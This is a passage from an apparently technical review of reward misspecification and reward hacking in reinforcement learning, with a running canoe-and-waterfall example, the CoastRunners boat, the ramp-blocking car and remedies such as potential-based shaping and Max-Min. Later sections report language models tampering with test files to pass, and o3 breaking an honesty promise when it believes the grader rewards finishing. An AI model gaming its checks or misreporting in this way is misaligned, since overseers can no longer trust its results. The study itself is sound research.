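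On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets 60 metres closer to the goal during one half of the lap and 60 metres further away during the other. If the reward is proportional to the ground gained, with no penalty for ground lost, the bicycle earns a reward for 60 metres on every lap and can repeat the lap indefinitely.

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four spots with a goal at the end. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and reaching the goal adds 100. The table compares two ways of rewarding the bicycle's movement toward the goal.

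| Added reward | Step towards the goal | Step away | There and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 for each step towards the goal | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 for each step towards, −3 for each step away | +2 | −4 | −2 |

With the one-sided bonus, each lap forward and back earns 1 unit. If later rewards count in full, the bicycle can always improve its score by riding one more lap before going to the goal. Discounting can hide this fault. When the discount factor is below about 0.995, the 100 units at the goal are worth more than any number of laps, so a designer who tested this bonus at 0.99 would see the bicycle ride straight to the goal.

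The last row of the table is a simple case of a general repair from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer picks a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its *potential*, and adds

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Over a trip of $T$ steps, all the potentials in between cancel:

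$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If $\gamma$ is 1, a lap that ends where it began adds nothing. If $\gamma$ is less than 1, the first term on the right shrinks to zero over a long trip, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on where the trip started, so it shifts the return of every policy equally and leaves their order unchanged. When trips can end, the designer also has to give every ending a potential of zero, because otherwise the last added reward would favour some endings over others.

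Ng and colleagues also prove that a bonus of any other form will change the best policy in at least some tasks, though it may be harmless in a particular one.

The guarantee limits what a potential can do. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner with this kind of bonus makes the same updates as one without it whose initial value estimates include the potential. The bonus therefore gives the learner a head start, and how much it helps depends on how good the designer's guess is. On a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in learning speed over ordinary bonuses, but the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to scaling, so a designer would have less to tune.

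A potential would not help the canoeist avoid falls. On the slow bank, the canoe can move from position 4 to position 0 either by going over the waterfall or by being thrown back upstream by turbulence. A potential based on the canoe's position adds the same amount in both cases, but a penalty for falling must apply only to the first. The change in position could not replace the position reward either, because every trip from the start would then have a total reward of zero, and all policies would score the same.

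### A target that comes back

Players of the boat-racing game CoastRunners score points by hitting targets along the course. Most people understand the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the score does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a learner on the score, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

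The boat found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% higher on average than human players. The loop worked because a target that reappears counts again, so a short circle through three targets can score more than a long course with many.

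*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) describes the targets as a bonus that is not potential-based. To make the bonus potential-based, the designer would have to include in the state a record of which targets the boat had already hit, and raise the potential only the first time it hit each one. The designer would then need a separate reward for finishing, because a potential alone cannot make one policy better than another.

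OpenAI does not report a run with a corrected reward. It suggests learning from human demonstrations, or from people's judgements of how well the boat did, and thinks a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. Its third suggestion is to infer a "common sense" reward from many similar games. But OpenAI points out that a learner trained on many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly apply the same penalty where leaving the road was far more serious. The canoeist's designer would face the same problem if they reused a game's fall penalty for a gas turbine.

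The boat's fault is easier to spot than the canoeist's, because anyone who watches the boat for a minute can see that it isn't racing. On the river, the best position-seeking policy in lane 3 falls about twice as often as the one in lane 2, but a short clip of either could show no falls or several. An observer would have to count falls over many trips to tell the two policies apart.

The boat's reward is also easier to fix. If it ignored repeat hits, a boat that raced properly would lose no reward, whereas a canoeist who falls less often usually has a lower average position.

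### Measuring the wrong part of a brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when they rewarded only a finished stack, because random movements almost never produce one. They therefore added rewards for the intermediate stages.

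| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | up to 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Holding the first brick and moving it towards the second | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

One draft of these rewards calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues identify the point as the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down raises that face, even though the brick is still lying on the table.

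Krakovna and colleagues present the height of this face as the reward for stacking, which is how many readers know the story. In their own account, Popov and colleagues used this reward for the grasping stage.

The published reward requires the brick to be at least 3 cm above the table, which Popov and colleagues say is possible only if the arm is holding it. Krakovna and colleagues add that a full description of a stack would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Both conditions are obvious to a person looking at the bricks, which is probably why a designer could forget to write them down. Choosing a better measurement fixes this fault but would not fix the one in the canoeist example.

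Popov and colleagues also describe an arm that wouldn't stack the brick because it would lose the grasping reward before it began to earn the stacking reward. A rough calculation with the published numbers shows how chance can produce this behavior. An arm that holds the brick next to its destination earns up to 0.5 per step, and one that has finished the stack earns 1. If a failed attempt means no more reward for the rest of the run, letting go is worthwhile only when it succeeds more than half the time. A beginner that succeeds less often earns more by holding on, but gets no practice at letting go. Uncertainty makes this learner too cautious, unlike the canoeist, who is too bold because of the position reward.

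Another of their repairs made the intermediate rewards unnecessary. They started each run at a random point along a successful run by a trained controller, instead of always starting with both bricks on the table. Some runs then began close to a finished stack, and the arm learned the whole task from the stacking reward alone within a million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots. This method requires a controller or a person that can already do the task.

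### Hopping forward and staying upright

The Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling over. Researchers use two standard versions to compare learning algorithms. Neither appears to have a glaring loophole, but which algorithm does better depends on the version used.

In the version from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test tasks, the robot earns a bonus for staying roughly upright and a reward for forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. The run ends if the robot topples. A robot that stands still therefore collects the upright bonus at every step, while one that falls loses all later bonuses. In the version from the DeepMind Control Suite, the robot has an extra joint and the reward stays between 0 and 1. A robot that topples there earns 0 but stays where it is until the run ends after 1,000 steps.

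Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, trained the same algorithms on both versions, with 30 runs of each. Soft actor-critic, which learns without a model of the robot, solved the Gym version but struggled with the DeepMind version. Two algorithms that learn a model did at least as well on the Gym version but earned no reward on the DeepMind version. A researcher might therefore recommend learning a model after using only the Gym version, but would advise against these two methods after using only the DeepMind version.

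Early endings can't account for most of the difference, even if ending the run after a fall makes learning easier. When Voelcker and colleagues removed the early ending from the Gym version, soft actor-critic and one of the model-based algorithms earned about as much as before, while the other model-based algorithm struggled. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the robot's body also differs between the versions.

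Early endings did seem to matter for a fourth algorithm, which gets no reward and learns behaviours that a second program can tell apart. Its developers had used the Gym version, where the robot learned a variety of movements. On the DeepMind version, Voelcker and colleagues found that the robot mostly went straight into a fixed pose and held it. Fixed poses are easy to tell apart, and a robot on the floor could hold one without ending the run.

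Voelcker and colleagues want researchers to study benchmarks themselves and explain why the one they choose suits their question, but they don't propose a corrected Hopper. Wet-Chicken also comes in several versions, so it needs the same care. An algorithm that does best on one version may not do best on another, even if papers call both Wet-Chicken.

### How people choose the numbers

Many practical rewards combine several measurements, and the designer has to choose how much each one counts. Knox and colleagues asked the teams behind the ten driving papers they examined how they had made this choice. All eight teams that replied had used trial and error. They trained a policy, looked at what it did, and changed the reward.

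Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people do this for an hour each. All had experience or training in reinforcement learning, and most were graduate students. They had to train a simulated agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry.

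Participants set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise would have matched the true score, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Still, 97% of participants added something to guide the agent.

More than half, 53%, submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one arrangement of food and water. One participant chose these values:

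| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Fed | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks reasonable by itself. The reward is highest when the agent is fed and not thirsty, and lowest when it is hungry and thirsty. But the agent earns 0.3 on most steps at the water, and a trip to the food risks thirst and a loss of 1 per step on the way back. It can collect the reward for drinking repeatedly, as the boat does with the targets in its lagoon.

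Booth and colleagues trace the mistake to how people think about rewards. Of the participants, 83% judged how good each state was by itself, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would stay at the water collecting it instead of looking for food. The same participant's final reward still gave 0.5 for that state, and with food and water in opposite corners, the best policy was again to stay hungry.

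Trial and error can also produce a reward that works only with the algorithm used to test it. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but predicts new data badly. They tested 5,196 rewards with one algorithm at each of two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.8, and ranked the rewards each time by the trained agents' true scores. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

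In a smaller test with 107 rewards and several algorithms, one reward produced 232,055 fed steps over a training run with one algorithm and 107 fed steps with another. The researchers chose this reward because its gap was large, so some of the gap was probably luck. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000.

Booth and colleagues report that 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68%) overfitted their rewards. The criterion was fairly easy to meet, since a participant counted as overfitting if any earlier reward beat the final one by an average of four fed steps per 200-step episode with at least one of three algorithms. The proportion who made a serious mistake of this kind may well be lower.

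The canoeist's reward has no weights to overfit, but adding a penalty for falls would introduce one. On the slow bank, the optimal policy stays the same over a wide range of penalties, but the policy a learning algorithm finds might change. A designer who tuned the penalty until one algorithm behaved well would have to recheck it after changing the algorithm or the discount factor.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a score to help designers check a reward against a person's judgement. It measures how closely the reward's ranking of sets of trips matches the person's preferences. The score is useful only if the person's stated preferences are accurate. A person who sees too few trips might not notice that one canoeist falls more often than another.

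### Rewards written by language models

Since about 2023, researchers have used language models to do much of this trial and error. In a method called Eureka, a language model reads a description of the task and writes eight reward functions as short programs. The system trains a policy on each, keeps the reward whose policy did best, and gives the model statistics from training so that it can write improved versions. In one run on a button-pressing task, the policy trained on the best of the first eight rewards succeeded 89% of the time, while the policy trained on the worst never succeeded.

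*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program and at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, compares six such methods on simulated robots. The language model never sees the reward that comes with each benchmark. But most of the methods use the benchmark's score to choose among the model's candidate rewards, so a fault in the score can affect which one they choose.

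On two tasks in which a humanoid robot should walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged the movement unnatural in all 9. Some robots flailed wildly. To find out whether the fault lay in the training or the benchmark, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both scored about as well as the trained policies. The benchmark's own reward therefore had loopholes, regardless of who wrote the rewards used in training.

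A robot that crosses a room by hopping backwards may be good enough for some purposes, but a result from a set of robotic care tasks is more worrying. A robot arm meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy did poorly on a separate reward in the same set of tasks, which is meant to reflect human preferences.

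The human evidence is limited because the only two raters helped write the paper. Their ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated well with the benchmark scores on tabletop tasks (0.78), but weakly on care tasks (0.36) and humanoid tasks (0.26). Some of the disagreement may come from the raters, since contact force isn't visible on video and forward speed is hard to judge when a robot moves strangely.

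The same limitation affects methods that replace the benchmark score with ratings from a vision-language model, an AI system that judges images of the robot. In the study, one such model kept rating clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. People noticed the problem when they watched the clips, and the researchers then re-rendered the clips.

Language models also seem to revise rewards much as people do. Most of the rewards they wrote were weighted sums of several measurements, and later rounds mainly changed the weights. This may be why extra rounds brought diminishing gains, since new weights can fix a term that counts for too much or too little but can't add a missing one. The researchers also built two methods that scored higher than the published ones, but no method they tested consistently combined success with natural movement on the care and humanoid tasks. They expect the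 gap between success and natural movement to widen as methods improve, unless the objective or the feedback also covers how the robot moves, but they have not tested this.

A language model told to get the canoeist close to the waterfall without falling would quite possibly include a penalty for falls in its first draft of the reward. If the system then ranked the drafts by average position, it would tend to discard that penalty. On the slow bank, a penalty of 100 units makes the canoeist aim for 0, which lowers the average position, so the draft that ignores falls would rank higher.

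## Experiments that score the proxy and the true reward side by side

A team that ranks policies by the proxy alone will miss any harm the proxy leaves out. In a simulator, researchers can measure that harm by defining both a proxy and a true reward. The learner trains on the proxy, while the simulator also records the true reward, which the learner never receives. The researchers then repeat the training with one thing changed, such as the size of the neural network, and compare both scores across the runs.

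On the slow bank, one can calculate both scores exactly for every policy. In larger simulators nobody can calculate the best policy, so the result depends on which policy a learner finds. A weak learner may miss a flaw in the proxy that a stronger one exploits, so these experiments often vary the learner's ability.

### Nine proxies in four simulators

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was the first systematic study of this kind. It covered four simulated tasks: steering self-driving cars through motorway traffic, setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing River Raid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots at targets.

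They sort proxy errors into three types. A *misweighting* includes the right quantities but gives some of them the wrong weight. An *ontological* error uses different quantities to express the same goal. A *scope* error measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. The table lists their nine proxies and what happened to the true reward as the learners became more capable.

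| Task | What the designer wants | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward drop? | Was the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes and gentle acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | – |
| Traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
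| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | A balance of health, economic and political costs | Penalises health costs too little | Misweighting | No | – |
| Pandemic | Same | Ignores political costs | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Glucose | Low cost of treatment | Penalises health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |
| River Raid | Points scored with smooth movement | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | – |
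| River Raid | Same | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | – |

Five of the nine proxies led to a drop in true reward, including one of the four misweightings and three of the four ontological errors. Nine hand-picked cases are too few to establish a rate, but the pattern is plausible because a term with too little weight still pushes the learner in the right direction, while a missing term has no effect.

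The canoeist's reward resembles the pandemic proxy that ignores political costs, so by this scheme its error is ontological. It could equally be classed as a misweighting that gives falls a weight of zero. The types are useful for thinking of ways a reward might be wrong, but they overlap.

Pan and colleagues varied the learner's ability in four ways, mainly by changing the number of parameters in the neural network. On the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks, larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. Longer training had a similar effect.

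They also changed how finely a self-driving car could control its acceleration, by rounding each action to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With smaller steps, the car earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. In the pandemic simulator, they gave the learner better information by testing more of the population at random. More testing tended to lower the true reward and had no clear effect on the proxy. In both cases, a designer who watched only the proxy would not have noticed the policy getting worse.

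### The car that stops on the ramp

The best-known case in the study is a self-driving car on a ramp that has to join a busy motorway. Liu and colleagues, who reuse the task, give the weights in both rewards:

$$\tilde R = V + A + 0.1H, \qquad R = C + A + 0.1H.$$

Here $\tilde R$ is the proxy and $R$ is the true reward. $V$ rises with the average speed of all the cars, and $C$ falls as their commutes get longer. $A$ covers acceleration and $H$ covers the gaps between cars. Each has the same weight in both rewards, so the rewards differ only in that the proxy uses speed where the true reward uses commute time.

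When Laidlaw and colleagues plotted speed against commute time for a car that follows a standard model of human driving, higher speeds went with shorter commutes. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, smaller networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp. This kept the cars behind it off the motorway and let the traffic already there continue at full speed.

An invented example shows why this raises the proxy reward. Suppose 18 cars are on the motorway and 2 are on the ramp, and each has 600 metres to cover. If the two ramp cars join, everyone slows from 30 to 24 metres per second. If the first ramp car stops instead, both ramp cars take 300 seconds.

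| | Car merges | Car stops on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 18 motorway cars | 24 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the 2 ramp cars | 24 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed | 24 m/s | 27 m/s |
| Average commute | 25 s | 48 s |

Blocking the ramp raises the average speed by an eighth but nearly doubles the average commute. It leaves 10% of the cars standing, so it scores higher under the proxy whenever merging would slow the traffic by more than 10%. A stationary car lowers the average speed by the same amount however long it waits, so the proxy limits the penalty for holding up the ramp cars. Their commutes grow with every second, and so does the penalty under the true reward.

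The change from merging to blocking came abruptly as the networks grew. Pan and colleagues call such a point a *phase transition*, and four of the five drops had one. In the traffic case, this is probably because a car that hesitates on the ramp and then joins anyway still slows the traffic, so the learner benefits only if the car stays put. The best policy on the slow bank also changes in jumps, at penalties of 28, 154 and 644.

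A sudden change is hard to predict from tests on smaller networks. A designer who tried several small networks would have seen both rewards rise and might reasonably have expected a larger network to do even better. The gradual decline on the glucose task would have been easier to notice, if someone was measuring the true reward.

Outside a simulator, there is usually no true reward to record, so Pan and colleagues also looked for a way to detect suspicious policies without one. Their detectors compare an unknown policy with a trusted one that has an acceptable true reward, and flag large differences in the probabilities the two give to each action in the same situations.

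The researchers scored each detector by how often it would rate a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so random guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from slightly below 50% to almost 90%, and no detector was best on every task. Detection is difficult partly because a better policy also differs from the trusted one. On the slow bank, such a detector would detect that the drifter and the canoeist who aims for 1 choose different strokes, but that difference alone wouldn't show which of them falls nine times as often.

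### The same simulators with a reference policy

Researchers have since reused the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators to test remedies. Laidlaw and colleagues added a reference policy to each. In the versions that Liu and colleagues used, the traffic policy imitates a model of human driving, and the glucose policy imitates a conventional controller with clinically tuned settings. The pandemic policy imitates a mixture of strategies, including some that governments used, according to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*.

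Two other tasks often appear alongside these three. In one, a robot on a small grid waters tomatoes, but the proxy reward also includes a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler. In the other, a language model writes answers to prompts. A reward model with 70 million parameters gives the proxy score, and one with 8 billion gives the true score.

Liu and colleagues compared several remedies on all five tasks, training every policy on the proxy alone. ORPO, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed, keeps the learned policy close to the reference policy, and ORPO\* uses a better-trained estimate of the distance between the two. Max-Min, which Liu and colleagues propose, trains the policy to do well under the worst true reward that would fit an assumed correlation with the proxy. Its linear version limits the possible true rewards to weighted sums of known quantities. Ensemble averages five reward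 models. Each cell gives the true score, then the proxy score in brackets, and higher is better for both.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (true score in thousands) | Tomatoes | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 (1,474) | −12.01 (−12.01) | −79.7 (−117.8) | 5.96 (6.37) | 15.97 (−0.29) |
| ORPO | −666 (1,543) | −12.84 (−10.61) | −49.7 (−67.5) | 9.10 (9.10) | 16.51 (−0.23) |
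| ORPO\* | −799 (1,501) | −11.06 (−11.06) | −48.3 (−59.6) | 7.96 (7.96) | – |
| Max-Min | −750 (1,547) | −11.01 (−11.01) | −48.2 (−66.4) | 8.24 (8.24) | 16.32 (−0.21) |
| Linear Max-Min | −675 (1,522) | −9.90 (−5.93) | – | – | – |
| Ensemble | – | – | – | – | 16.12 (−0.17) |

Of the 17 trained results, 16 have a better true score than the reference policy. The exception is ORPO on the pandemic task, where the proxy score rose and the true score fell below the reference. This result meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, although they designed ORPO to prevent it.

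In the pandemic task, the true reward equals the proxy minus a political penalty, so the gap between the two scores is the size of that penalty. It is zero for the reference policy, 2.23 for ORPO and 3.97 for Linear Max-Min. Linear Max-Min had the largest penalty but still earned the best true score, because it did so well on everything else. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether the researchers weighted politics correctly.

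On the written answers, the three trained policies rank in opposite orders on the proxy and the true reward. Ensemble has the highest proxy score and the lowest true score, and ORPO has the reverse. In traffic, Max-Min has the highest proxy score but comes third of four on the true reward.

The table has no row for a learner trained on the proxy without any remedy, so it compares the remedies but doesn't show how much damage they prevent. Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to improve the worst case rather than the average true score, and the gap is much wider in the worst case. In traffic, with rewards rescaled so that the reference policy scores zero, the worst-case score is about −268 for Max-Min and −19,600 for ORPO.

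Both methods have a setting for how cautious the learner should be, and the results depend heavily on it. On the tomato task, Max-Min's true score is 6.65 when it assumes a correlation of 0.6 but only 0.16 when it assumes 0.7, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy. In traffic, only two of the eight settings from 0.1 to 0.8 beat the reference. Liu and colleagues chose their settings by the worst-case score, which a designer can estimate without the true reward. They point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose theirs by the true reward, which no designer would have in practice.

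In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use the three simulators to test rewards without training a policy on each one. They asked a language model to write reward functions and checked how closely each function's ranking of 500 recorded runs matched the true reward's ranking. Giving the model a very detailed description of the true reward often led to a reward no better aligned than one written without any description. Their own method did better. It has language models propose a few measurable features, then sets their weights by asking for preferences between imagined outcomes.

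The 500 runs came from policies at various stages of training on the true reward. That training doesn't encourage a policy to block a ramp to raise average speed, so the runs probably contain few examples of the behaviour a flawed reward would produce. A proxy reward could rank the runs almost perfectly and still fail once a learner optimised it. The check is quick and useful for catching gross errors, but it can't replace training a policy on the proxy and examining how it behaves.

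The earlier results may also understate what a stronger optimiser would do. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) uses a language model to search for policies in the same three simulators, treating them as ordinary control tasks. The glucose task alone requires 5,760 decisions, one dose every five minutes for 20 days. On glucose and traffic, the language model's policies did substantially better than the best that conventional reinforcement learning found with the same budget. If more capable agents expose flaws in a reward, as Pan and colleagues found, their experiment is worth repeating with this kind of search.

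### A number puzzle with an exact answer

Language models are harder to study this way because a program can rarely compute their true reward. Wang and colleagues add that hacking in these models seldom looks like total failure at the task. The model learns to produce output that looks good to the evaluator, so anyone who relies on the same evaluator sees only success.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures both rewards on a number puzzle. The model must combine all the numbers it is given, using ordinary arithmetic, to reach a target. It can edit both the file containing its solution and the file containing the test that checks it. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle, which a separate program can verify exactly with very little computation. A run counts as hacking when the proxy reward is 1 and the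 true reward is 0.

| | Puzzle solved | Puzzle not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Test passes | Success | Hacking |
| Test fails | Missed credit | Failure |

Researchers trained eight openly available models directly on the proxy, plus a small reward for correct formatting. Two learned to hack the proxy, while the other six got better at the puzzle even though they could have cheated throughout. The imperfect reward did no visible harm to most of the models, at least over this length of training.

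Many developers first train a model to imitate examples from a stronger one, and doing so changed the result. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They kept the 15,599 that passed the test, which is common practice. But cheating solutions also passed, so the filter could not remove them. About 1.2% of the remaining examples, or roughly 190, were cheats.

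Models that had imitated these examples began the next stage with a hacking rate near zero. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, several previously honest models were exploiting the test. The most affected, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended with a hacking rate of 96.3%. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without any examples, reached 60.7%. As hacking spread, the share of puzzles the models really solved fell, so the models were cheating on some puzzles they would otherwise have solved.

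The examples influenced how the models cheated as well as how often. The larger model almost always tampered with the test, while the smaller one changed the puzzle to something it could solve.

Susceptibility to hacking varied considerably between models. Llama3.1-8B hardly hacked at all after imitating the same examples, though it is about the same size as the model that hacked most. To check whether resistant models had seen too few cheats, Khalifa and colleagues trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. All three started hacking earlier when the set contained more cheats. In one model, the hacking rate rose to about 80% at all three proportions. In another, it levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples were cheats, and at roughly 50% when 10% or 20% were.

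Because the size of the set stayed the same, the difference must come from the proportion of cheats. The experiment does not measure how common such contamination is in commercial training data, but it shows that filtering examples by the proxy leaves in the behaviour that the proxy fails to catch. Khalifa and colleagues also found that models trained on the puzzle went on to cheat on standard programming tests, so the harm can spread beyond the task with the flawed reward.

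### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that scores high on both rewards may do the intended task because that is its aim, or because it has learned to work out what the grader rewards. The two kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tells them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

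Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, then give both the same task. In the first set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while company leaders value honesty. In the second, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished at any cost. If the model follows the grader, the first copy should try to finish the task at any cost and the second should act honestly. If it ignores the grader, both copies should behave in much the same way, apart from any effect of what the leaders want.

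The documents give the model its belief about the grader beforehand, so the task itself contains no hint. Describing the grader in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may recognise the description as a test and choose whatever it predicts the testers hope to see.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 taken from different points in one long reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. In one task, the model has promised its supervisor to be honest and can finish the work only by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which it did so.

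| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often with no documents as with documents describing a grader that rewards finishing. Documents describing a grader that rewards honesty did change its behaviour, so its honesty in that condition depended largely on its belief about what would score well. A designer who had seen only the 9% figure would have thought the late version the more trustworthy of the two.

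A difference between two versions on one task could be a fluke. Højmark and colleagues also tested choices of coding style where neither option is better in itself, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the strength of this trend varied from test to test. When the conflict in the documents was between two parties other than the grader, behaviour changed comparatively little over training, so later versions were probably not just more easily swayed by documents.

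Training a model to cheat strengthened the same tendency. The average shift in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit its rewards, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

This study doesn't record a true reward alongside the proxy during training, so it can't show that o3 performed worse as training went on. It measures a disposition that would do harm if the grader were wrong. Højmark and colleagues think more training will strengthen the disposition, because working out what the grader rewards helps in many tasks. Their o3 results fit that explanation but come from a single training run.

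### Who chose the true reward

Researchers choose the true reward in these simulators, and they have made opposite choices for the glucose task. Pan and colleagues used treatment cost as the true reward and health risk as the proxy, reasoning that some patients can't afford the treatment with the lowest risk. Laidlaw and colleagues, and later Liu and colleagues, used health risk as the true reward and cost as the proxy. So a policy that spends more money to lower the patient's risk is a failure in the 2022 version but the intended result in the later ones.

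Either choice is defensible, and most people would want a mixture of the two. But "the true reward fell" then means that the score fell on a formula somebody chose. In the written-answer task, the true reward is also unreliable because it is the score from a larger reward model, which makes errors of its own. Only the number puzzle has a true reward that hardly anyone would dispute.

Researchers also usually plant the flaw. They deliberately added the large bonus for standing at a sprinkler, for example, and Pan and colleagues chose to replace commute time with speed. A planted flaw is likely to be bigger and easier to find than one a careful designer misses, so the share of learners that exploit it is weak evidence of the share of real projects that go wrong.

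Testing on planted flaws can also make a remedy look more effective than it is. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of hacking with a method that gives the reward less weight wherever the learner's estimates, or the people rating its behaviour, disagree. The method assumes that the reward is most wrong where disagreement is greatest, and Singha tested it with three simulated raters. That assumption would fail on the river. Raters asked for the canoe's position would all give the same number, and the estimates of a learner with enough data would agree, but the reward would still not account for the waterfall.

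Khalifa and colleagues share the concern about artificial loopholes and modelled theirs on one that other researchers had found in real training systems, where coding agents could edit their own tests. The loophole is therefore realistic, but they still left it open on purpose, whereas a company that knew about it could lock the test file.

The main defence of these experiments is that nobody could measure the loss without a known true reward. A real traffic authority that rewarded speed would see speeds go up. It would find out that commutes had got longer only by measuring them, and it could then reward shorter commutes directly. Only an experiment that withholds a known reward from the learner can show how much worse the results are when the designer lacks that reward.

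Comparisons within an experiment are also more reliable than the rates. Pan and colleagues kept the flawed reward fixed and changed only the learner, so the switch from merging to blocking is a change in the learner's behaviour. Readers who would have weighted speed and commute times differently can still judge a car that stops on the ramp.

Researchers can rely less on a single choice of true reward by scoring a finished policy under many possible ones. Liu and colleagues did this for the traffic and pandemic tasks, drawing 1,000 sets of weights at each assumed level of correlation with the proxy. Max-Min had the highest average score over a wide range of levels, and the reference policy had the lowest at every level. This method addresses uncertainty about the weights but not about which quantities to include, because every set used the same list. If the list for a canoeist contained only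 position and paddling effort, none of the sampled rewards would account for going over the waterfall.

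## Pricing or forbidding the fall

A designer who knows that falls matter can account for them when setting the task. The simplest way is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward each time the canoeist falls. The designer can also cap the fall rate or remove dangerous strokes from the canoeist's available actions.

### A price per fall

On the slow bank, the best policy changes only at penalties of 28, 154 and 644 units, so a rough guess at the right penalty for a fall is often good enough, but a guess 100 times too high or too low does harm.

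| Real cost of a fall | Penalty in the reward | What the canoeist does | True score | Best true score on this bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | Always paddles back | 0.21 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 10 | Aims for 1 | −9.06 | 0.11 |

The canoeist hardly leaves the start if the penalty for falling is too high, and takes reckless risks if it is too low. Staying near the start loses at most the position the canoeist could have reached, while the loss from recklessness grows with the actual harm of a fall. A designer who is unsure should therefore probably choose the higher penalty.

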